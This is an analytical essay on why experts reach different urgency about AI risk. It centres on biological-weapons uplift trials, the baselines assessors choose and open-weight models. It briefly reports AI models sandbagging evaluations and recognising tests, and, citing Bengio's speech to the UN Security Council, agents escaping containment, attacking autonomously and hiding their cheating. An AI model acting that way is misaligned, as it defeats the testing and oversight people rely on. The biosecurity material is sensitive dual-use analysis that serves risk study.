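# Why expert assessments of AI risk reach different urgency from similar evidence

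## How a risk assessment turns evidence into a judgement of urgency

An AI risk assessment judges how likely and how severe some harm from AI is, usually to inform a decision by a government, company or regulator. The harms range from job losses and computer break-ins to biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can switch off. Assessors work largely from the same public test results, experiments and reported incidents, but they reach very different views on how soon anyone needs to act, even when they have worked on an assessment together.

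The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brought together experts who disagree about AI risk. It is the second edition of a regular scientific account of AI's abilities and dangers, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Its Senior Advisers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe for humanity. They also include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, whose colleague Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to absorb AI much as it absorbed earlier technologies.

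### What the contributors agreed on

Part of the explanation is how Bengio and colleagues produced their report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than thirty people wrote the report, and by their count more than a hundred experts contributed in all. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the panel, the Senior Advisers and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and decided the final text. They state in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual adviser or writer, or the governments behind it. The inclusion of Narayanan and Hinton on the list therefore shows only that they advised on the report.

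Bengio and colleagues claim "a high degree of convergence" on core findings: AI's abilities have improved faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current ways of managing those risks are improving but remain insufficient. They also record open disagreement about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether present safeguards will be enough. They present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from no further progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. They consider all four plausible and find little agreement on which is most likely. Experts also disagree about loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems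 will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and about whether new kinds of work will appear.

The contributors agree mostly about the present and the recent past, and disagree mostly about the future. The wording they agree on is also broad enough to fit very different views of urgency. Someone who thinks the world has two years to make its safeguards adequate and someone who thinks it has twenty can both accept that today's safeguards are insufficient. And because the contributors make no specific policy recommendations, they did not have to agree on how soon anyone should act.

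### Risk and urgency

Probability is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, money or another suitable unit. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them to get an expected loss. Urgency is how much a decision-maker loses by acting later instead of now. A modest risk can therefore be more urgent than a large one if the chance to prevent it is about to pass and there is plenty of time to deal with the large one.

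In a hypothetical case, two assessors, Ines and Paul, study a possible AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid. Both estimate a 10 per cent chance of an attack in the next ten years and £10 billion in damage if it happens, which gives an expected loss of £1 billion. They also agree that the attack cannot come in the first five years, that it is equally likely in each of the five after that, and that a safeguard costing £200 million would prevent it completely. They disagree only about how long engineers would need to build the safeguard, which Ines puts at one year and Paul at five.

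A minister asks Ines and Paul whether to start work on the safeguard now or in three years. If Ines is right, waiting does no harm, because the safeguard would still be ready by the end of year four, before the danger begins. If Paul is right, work started now would finish just in time, but work started in three years would finish at the end of year eight, leaving the grid exposed for three of the five dangerous years. Paul therefore puts the loss from waiting at three-fifths of £1 billion, or £600 million, and sees the decision as urgent, while Ines sees no urgency.

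Waiting may even save money. Suppose research due in three years will settle whether the attack is possible, and both assessors think the odds are even. Half the time the country would learn that it can keep its £200 million, so waiting for the research is worth £100 million on average. Ines should advise waiting, but Paul should advise starting today, because £100 million is far too little to cover £600 million. A sound estimate of the building time would resolve their disagreement at once, whereas estimates of the attack's probability would have to change a great deal to do so. The building time is therefore the crux of their dispute, the question whose answer would change what one of them concludes.

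### The choices between a finding and a judgement

Assessors can differ in this way at many more points in a real assessment. For example, Bengio and colleagues report in their biology chapter that o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. An assessor must make at least six choices before that number can support advice to a minister.

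An assessor first sets the scope, which is the range of AI systems, harms and places the assessment covers. Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. Users can remove these safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An assessor who excludes open-weight models may well find less to worry about.

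The assessor also needs a counterfactual baseline, which is the situation without the AI system. For pathogens, that baseline includes the large amount of information already on the internet. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the baseline tools, and comparing a model's score with experts' scores does not provide it. The related term "marginal risk" means the risk a system adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Uplift depends on the threat actor, meaning the person, group or state that the assessor supposes will misuse the system, with given skills, resources and intent. A trained virologist may have little use for a chatbot's advice, while a beginner may need it badly but still lack equipment, regulated materials and laboratory practice. Whether AI mainly helps beginners or experts is still in dispute.

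Every assessment also has a time window, the period its judgement covers, even if nobody has written it down. A judgement of "no serious danger" may be sound for the next twelve months but useless for the next ten years. Any window longer than a few months also requires a forecast of how AI, its use and the defences against it will change, and informed people's forecasts differ widely. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

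Assessors must finally choose how much proof to require. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon, although nobody had established that they would. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT Agent, calling the step precautionary. A company that required proof of danger could have seen the same results and released its model without the extra safeguards.

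### Benchmarks, trials and incidents

How much proof is available depends on the kind of evidence, and three kinds turn up again and again.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems. It is fairly cheap to run and easy to repeat, and researchers can use it to compare this year's systems with last year's. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks under those conditions. The score can overstate the system's ability, because the test questions may have been in its training data or the multiple-choice format may allow shortcuts. It can also understate that ability if the testers fail to draw out everything the system can do, or if the system stalls where a human partner could easily have helped. Performance on one test may also be a poor guide to performance on a harder one. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that finished in the top 3 per cent of a hacking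 competition at high-school level and solved nothing in a professional one. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

In a controlled trial, researchers give one group of people an AI system and another group only baseline tools, such as an internet search, and compare how the two groups perform. They call the trial an uplift study when its purpose is to measure uplift. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the difference in performance is an estimate of what the AI contributed. Benchmarks cannot provide this estimate, and neither can participants' own impressions. In one study, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent on complex coding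 tasks.

The weaknesses of trials are mostly practical. Asking volunteers to make a weapon could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Someone then has to argue that success at the substitute task predicts success at making a weapon. Many trials are also small, and a small trial can miss a slight difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. By the time the results appear, the public may already be using considerably better models than the volunteers had.

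Incidents are harms, or near misses, that happen outside the laboratory. A single well-documented incident establishes that a kind of harm is possible more firmly than any test score does. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Incidents are much weaker evidence of cause and frequency. A rise in recorded cyberattacks may mean that attackers are using AI, or that defenders have become better at noticing attacks. AI companies can monitor their own services for misuse, but they can't monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. If a harm has never happened, the lack of incidents offers little reassurance, because the record would look the same whether there were no danger or the harm were three years away.

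Benchmarks, trials and incidents also arrive at different times. A benchmark score can come out on the day of a model's release, a trial takes months, and an incident usually comes only after someone has been harmed. Assessors who require incidents before calling a risk urgent will therefore tend to do so late, while those who act on benchmarks will raise more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action may be useless or harmful but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI made much the same point in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

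### Contradictions and answers to different questions

Many assessments that sound opposed can both be true. For example, "there is no proof that this model helps novices build weapons" and "we cannot rule out that it does" may both accurately describe the same test results. People who make these two statements will often recommend opposite actions. They disagree about how much proof to require, so repeating the tests may do little to settle the dispute.

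Assessments can also differ in urgency because they were written at different times. In February 2026 a group led by Bengio wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that nobody had reported a real-world cyberattack that was autonomous from start to finish. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio urged governments to act now. He said that in recent months AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide that they had cheated. The two statements need not contradict each other, because the evidence in the February text stops before December 2025 and the incidents came later. Bengio was also speaking for himself in September, so he was free to recommend what the joint text had left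 open. The incidents are alarming, but that doesn't establish that they come near to loss of control in the strict sense, which means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Other disagreements remain after this kind of sorting. The AI experts who answered 20 per cent and the superforecasters who answered 8 per cent were answering the same question, about the same systems and the same few years. The outcome will give some evidence about who judged better, though it cannot prove either figure wrong. The dispute over loss of control is harder to settle. Some experts think AI systems will never develop the abilities it would take, while others think even human extinction is plausible. These views contradict each other, but no amount of waiting could confirm that AI systems will never develop those abilities.

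## Which AI systems are assessed: two reports on biological weapons

Two American reports from 2025 appear to contradict each other about AI and biological weapons. In March, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch, and that physically making one remained a serious obstacle. In December, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the policy research institute RAND, concluded that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. A minister who had read only the Academies' findings might put the matter off for a few years, while one who had read only the RAND paper would want to act at once.

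Much of the contrast comes from which AI systems each report assessed. The Academies' committee assessed biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Brent and McKelvey assessed foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A biological design tool may propose a protein that does not exist in nature, but it won't teach anyone how to work in a laboratory, whereas a chatbot can keep answering a beginner's questions about it.

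A 2023 presidential order on AI called for the study, and the committee's instructions were to examine how tools trained on biological data might affect the design of agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. It therefore left out general chatbots, although it included language models trained specifically on biological data. It also worked without classified information. Its members pointed out that they had not produced a formal risk assessment, which would have to consider intent and other factors as well as technical capability. Their findings therefore do not prove that AI poses little biological risk.

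### Designing a new virus

Biologists engineer organisms in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. The committee found that AI helps most with design, and assessed how much it could help with three design tasks of increasing difficulty. Existing tools could already design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. They could perhaps model a few features relevant to making an existing pathogen more virulent, but with serious limitations, and none could design a virus from scratch.

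The National Academies based that last finding on how viruses work and on a lack of data. How dangerous a virus is depends on many parts of its genome acting together, and on how the host responds. To design a dangerous virus, an AI model would have to learn which sequences produce which behaviour. It would need a large dataset linking the two, and the committee knew of none. By comparison, to train a model that predicts protein structures, AlphaFold's developers could draw on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists have collected over 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes Covid-19, but they have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them.

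More data might not be enough, because small changes to a virus can have large and unpredictable effects. The committee thought that even the best AI tools and the fastest computers might fail to predict how a new virus would evolve. It gave the example of a family of harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers have unusually good data on these viruses, yet they still have to generate many candidate designs and narrow them down through repeated laboratory tests.

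The argument's remaining premise is that a design harms nobody until someone makes it. Physical production takes skill, money and equipment, and the committee wrote that this bottleneck "is not affected by the capabilities of AI biological models". That claim is stronger than the committee's account a few pages later, where it says that AI can reduce the testing needed to a potentially manageable amount. Someone still has to do the remaining tests, but reducing their number eases the bottleneck.

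### Guiding a person through known work

Brent and McKelvey ask whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus that already exists. This requires no scientific discovery, and nobody has to predict whether the virus will work, because it is already known to. The difficult part is the laboratory work, which many biosecurity experts believe depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If they are right, a chatbot that communicates in words cannot supply that skill.

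Brent and McKelvey think this belief has led AI companies and others to underestimate the danger. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that sets out their reasoning, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who both held that people know a good deal that they cannot fully state. Brent and McKelvey reply that "tacit knowledge" is a label for several separate abilities, many of which people can describe once they try. A baker, for example, may say that dough is ready when it feels right, which doesn't help a beginner, but a patient baker can also describe how far it should stretch before it tears, and that part of the skill is then no longer tacit.

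Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned what he needed largely from the internet, solving problems as they came up. They judge that his chemistry was more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. They also review past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. From this material they list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, which a language model could explain in words.

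They then held conversations with three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their test case was the recovery of live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and they judged all three models' guidance accurate. They concluded that these models had already increased the risk and that the same kind of help would extend to other viruses. They want better benchmarks, built around the elements of success, but in the June 2025 version of the paper they conceded that these might already come too late to do much good.

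The conversations are good evidence of what the models could write, but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it, because no beginner took the guidance into a laboratory. Breivik's work was in chemistry, not biology, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. He also had no chatbot, and if a determined amateur could manage such work with the internet alone, part of the danger existed before these models did. Brent and McKelvey's argument that AI raises the risk therefore also requires that many would-be attackers lack Breivik's persistence or ability and that a model would make up for it, which is plausible but can't be established from his case.

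### Where the premises conflict

Most of the premises in the two reports are compatible, and a reader could accept everything the committee wrote about design and everything Brent and McKelvey wrote about the accuracy of the chatbots' guidance. The complexity of viruses, the shortage of data and the unpredictability of evolution are obstacles to designing something new, but they hardly matter to a person copying a virus that scientists have already described. A chatbot's ability to explain known laboratory work also doesn't show that a biological design tool could invent a pandemic virus.

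The conflict begins with physical production, though the committee's wording leaves some room for both reports to be right. The committee said only that *biological* models do not affect the bottleneck, and Brent and McKelvey were writing about chatbots. Part of the bottleneck is also specific to new designs, which need repeated testing because nobody knows whether they work. But the committee also wrote that the fundamental problems of producing and delivering biological weapons had not changed in recent years. If Brent and McKelvey are right that chatbots can guide an amateur through the laboratory stage, one of those problems has changed a good deal. Others may not have changed, since Brent and McKelvey's test case ends with a live virus and the committee treats large-scale production and dispersal as further problems.

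The two reports also disagree about tacit knowledge. The committee considered the possibility that AI agents would one day reduce how much of it an attacker needs. Brent and McKelvey think assessors should already have stopped relying on it as a barrier.

Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "tacit knowledge". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a safety document for two open-weight models, describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote questions meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model tested scored above 63 per cent, the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, but none scored above the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. Under the strict definition, tacit knowledge cannot be written down, so the knowledge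 in these questions was not tacit. Under a looser definition, tacit knowledge is whatever people normally learn through laboratory work, and the models had a lot of it. Bengio and colleagues use the looser definition when they write that general-purpose AI can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'".

Brent and McKelvey argue convincingly that some laboratory know-how can be written down, but they have not shown that a beginner could succeed without the rest. A chatbot can help only with a problem that its user has noticed and can describe, and noticing problems is a large part of what practice teaches. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI often raised beginners to expert level, but its tasks were all done on a computer and involved no manual laboratory work. An uplift study in a real laboratory is a more direct test.

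### A review that covered both kinds of system

Scope does not explain the whole disagreement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assessed both chatbots and biological design tools. If scope were the whole explanation, it should have found little to fear from the design tools and a good deal to fear from the chatbots. Instead it concluded that biological harms from both kinds of AI "remain a future risk rather than an immediate threat". Its thirteen authors came from universities, a research institute and AI companies, and they included Sayash Kapoor, who also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

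Peppin and colleagues largely agreed with the Academies on design tools. Biological data is expensive to produce, and companies keep much of it to themselves. AlphaFold's predictions had proved less useful in some drug research than structures determined by experiment. They also argued that using such tools well takes expertise, and that the risk therefore comes mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

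Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether AI chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. One study did not compare chatbots with the internet. RAND, which later published Brent and McKelvey's report, ran another with 45 participants and found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. OpenAI's study, with 100 participants, also found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for Peppin and colleagues to tell whether the difference was statistically significant. They acknowledged that this literature was small and immature.

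Their second argument, which does not depend on those results, is that information is only an early step in an attack. An attack also requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and release of the agent, so better information may barely change the chance of success. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. In discussing design tools, they also appealed to tacit knowledge, quoting a complaint that its importance "is commonly overlooked". Brent and McKelvey make nearly the opposite complaint. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper from August 2025, contrasts the two teams' findings and suggests that chatbots and biological tools present a clearer risk in combination.

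Narrower differences in scope partly explain why the two teams disagree about chatbots, though the kind of system assessed cannot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* first appeared in December 2024, and its conclusion about chatbots relied on studies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which were older than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned. The teams also concentrated on different threat models, or paths to harm. Peppin and colleagues assessed chatbots as a source of information and plans. They noted that chatbots might also help with laboratory troubleshooting, but few studies of this existed and they left it out of their main analysis, whereas Brent and McKelvey focused on it.

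The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to conclude when there is little evidence. Peppin and colleagues asked whether published research supported the alarm about AI and biological weapons, and quoted Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Brent and McKelvey asked whether published research supported the reassurance. The answer to both questions could be no, because so few studies are available.

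*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, also covers both kinds of system, and its conclusions are closer to Brent and McKelvey's. It treats lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate misuse risk and pathogen design as the gravest long-term one. Its researchers think physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". They were also able to consider newer systems, including Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world.

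### Designed viruses and agents that use the tools

Genome design has moved quickly since the Academies' report came out. Six months later, in September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University released a preprint on viruses that an AI model had designed. The journal *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to The New York Times (2026), the team further trained a model called Evo on one well-studied virus and about 15,000 of its relatives, all of which infect only bacteria. They made 285 of the genomes that Evo generated, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural one.

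This does not refute the committee's finding about pandemic viruses. The new viruses are harmless to people and, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, more than 90 per cent similar to known ones. Evo had a large family of close relatives to work from, so "from scratch" would overstate what it did. About 94 per cent of the genomes failed, and the team had to find the working ones by laboratory testing, as the committee would have expected. Still, one research group can test 285 candidates, which makes it harder to argue that AI has no effect on the physical bottleneck. The committee had also said that a fresh risk assessment should follow if AI could predictably generate a new working virus, and 16 successes in 285 attempts is at least a step towards that.

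The shortage of data on dangerous viruses remains, partly because the researchers chose to keep viruses that infect people out of Evo's training, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi. In a commentary reported by Scientific American, Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke praised this precaution but warned that others could partly undo it with further training. They said it was an open question how easy that would be. Allison Berke of RAND told the magazine that nobody has a good sense of how quickly an early ability to design viruses would become a full one. The committee's finding was about the tools of 2024, so it is a poor basis for planning several years ahead.

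Chatbots and biological design tools are also becoming less separate, because AI agents can run other software, including design tools. The Academies' committee had considered this as a future development, and an appendix to its report called the combination of language models with biology-specific tools "a promising frontier". By June 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) had found that agents could manage initial interactions with such tools, which could reduce the expertise users need. The paper recommended further tests of whether agents can do design work.

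In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared AI agents with PhD biologists on some practical tasks in assembling viral DNA. Leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. No model could automate the whole process.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief that describes two ways in which AI agents using biological design tools could add to the danger. An agent could choose a design tool for a beginner, prepare the inputs and explain the results. It could also help an expert combine several tools to produce something more harmful than the expert could have designed alone. The brief is preliminary and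 mostly describes what agents "may" do, but if it is right, it weakens the premise, shared by the Academies and Peppin and colleagues, that biological design tools are useful mainly to people with expertise. An agent would not by itself remove the need for physical production, although the Forum expects automated laboratories that take orders remotely to lower that barrier too.

The Forum also warns that assessors who test the agent and the design tool separately may miss abilities that the two have in combination. The Academies' committee did not test chatbots, and Brent and McKelvey did not test design tools. Peppin and colleagues assessed both, but separately.

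## What the risk is compared with: uplift trials and marginal risk

The same AI system can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline it is compared with. One baseline is a world with no such technology, where a person has only textbooks and memory. Another is the tools people already have, chiefly internet search. An assessor can also compare the system with rival AI models already on the market, since someone who can't use one company's chatbot may use another's.

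Suppose that 1,000 beginners attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. Ten would succeed with textbooks alone, 40 with internet search, 58 with the best chatbot already available, and 60 with a new chatbot that a company wants to release. The new chatbot makes success six times as likely as textbooks do and one and a half times as likely as search does, but only about 3 per cent more likely than the existing chatbot does. A campaigner could accurately cite the sixfold increase to argue that the new chatbot is dangerous, and the company could just as accurately cite the 3 per cent increase to argue that it is harmless.

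The appropriate baseline depends on the decision. If the company is deciding only whether to release this chatbot, it should look at the two extra successes. A parliament considering safeguards for every chatbot should look at the 20 extra successes over search, because its law would cover the existing chatbot too. A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stock should consider all 60 successes, regardless of the tools used. The ministry may therefore have an urgent problem even though the new release adds almost nothing to it.

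### Beginners in a laboratory

Most uplift trials compare AI with internet search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were much shorter.

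The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff taught the participants safety rules and some general techniques for using AI, but no biology. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

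Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, too few to rule out that AI helped. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and forecasters in a companion study also expected far more successes than there were. Hong's team calculated that, at the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed a rise in completion from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. It would have missed a tripling of the odds more than a quarter of the time.

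Other measurements from the trial are more informative because more people got part of the way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the team divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

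In the same paper, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a considerable help. They put the chance that AI helps at about 85 per cent. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and it describes an average task rather than the completion of a whole virus. It still gives a rough ceiling, because the results should have looked quite different if mid-2025 chatbots had made beginners ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

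The AI group struggled with getting correct information as well as with manual lab work. They ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

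### Beginners at a computer

A second trial from February 2026 also compared AI with internet search, and its result looks far more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain much of the difference in results.

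Fifty-seven beginners answered questions or wrote code for eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the multiple-choice and written problems, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, each working either only with AI or only without it. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from a few people who each gave many answers.

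The figure of 4.16 is also an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure and is larger here than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. On a test of practical virology, they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for beginners without AI and 22.2 per cent for experts without AI, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

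On one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem, AI gave beginners no advantage. Those with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58 per cent, which the researchers treated as a tie. They had given both groups the scientific paper describing the method, and they suspected this had removed most of AI's advantage. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. If the researchers' explanation is right, much of AI's help on the other sets came from finding the right information, and an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less from a chatbot than one who starts with a search engine.

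The two trials are consistent, since AI can greatly improve a beginner's answers about biology while making a small or moderate difference to what the beginner can produce in a laboratory. But people who have already made up their minds can quote either trial selectively. Those who think the danger is exaggerated can cite the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent from the laboratory without mentioning how few people succeeded, while those who are worried can cite the 4.16 without mentioning that no one in that trial did any laboratory work.

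The researchers also drew different policy lessons. The computer study called on governments and developers either to show that AI models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to install much stronger safeguards before wide release. Hong and colleagues asked for repeated testing in real laboratories. They also warned against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them would improve.

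### Trained biologists

Several of Anthropic's tests in 2026 used people with doctorates in biology but no background in weapons, who should notice a model's mistakes more quickly than beginners would. In April, Anthropic reported one such trial in the system card, or safety document, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not generally released. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

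The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. The model therefore helped compared with search, but it fell well short of what an attacker would need, because nobody wrote a complete protocol and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to regard an average below 1.8 as notable.

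The comparison with earlier models is harder to interpret. People using Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may not have been less capable, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work and the other groups had three. Each group also had only about ten people, so chance could explain much of the difference. Small trials like these can show a large advantage over the internet, but they are poorly suited to showing whether one release is slightly more dangerous than the last.

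In September, Anthropic compared specialists and generalists working with Claude Mythos 5.1. It paired PhD biologists with experts in using language models and asked the five resulting teams to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the three teams of general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. The trial doesn't measure uplift over search, because Anthropic describes no group that worked without the model.

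Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without AI, but such impressions are weak evidence. Over the weeks of the laboratory trial, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people who had only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped.

By November, graders were estimating uplift in working days. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which graders judged that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. But no plan to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a model can save experts a lot of time without giving them a workable plan.

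All these exercises with biologists ended with a written plan, and Anthropic acknowledges a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out. Hong and colleagues' trial tested hands-on work, but with beginners and with models that are now more than a year old. Neither establishes what a trained biologist could do in a laboratory with a current model, which is arguably the more worrying case.

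### The dispute over open-weight models

The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models. Opponents of releasing the most capable models this way point out that a company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Supporters reply that much of the same help is already available elsewhere, and that outside researchers benefit from studying and adapting the models.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to structure this argument. An assessor first names a specific threat, then asks how large the risk is, and how good the defences are, without open models. The assessor then looks for evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain. They applied these steps to existing studies of misuse and found that many had left some out. For instance, researchers might show that a chatbot could supply dangerous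 biological information but not check whether a search engine would supply it too. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to establish how large or small the marginal risk of open models was.

OpenAI used a similar comparison in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, as an attacker might, and compared it with open models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models came close to the modified gpt-oss without any special training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It also relied on the finding that the modified model fell short of the company's own threshold for high capability.

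An open model's marginal risk also depends on how well other companies protect their models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. If safeguards stop so few people, removing them adds little risk. Anthropic has since applied real-time filters to requests about biology on its most capable models. If those filters work, would-be attackers have fewer alternatives, so an equally capable open model adds more risk than it would have before, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

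### How small increases add up

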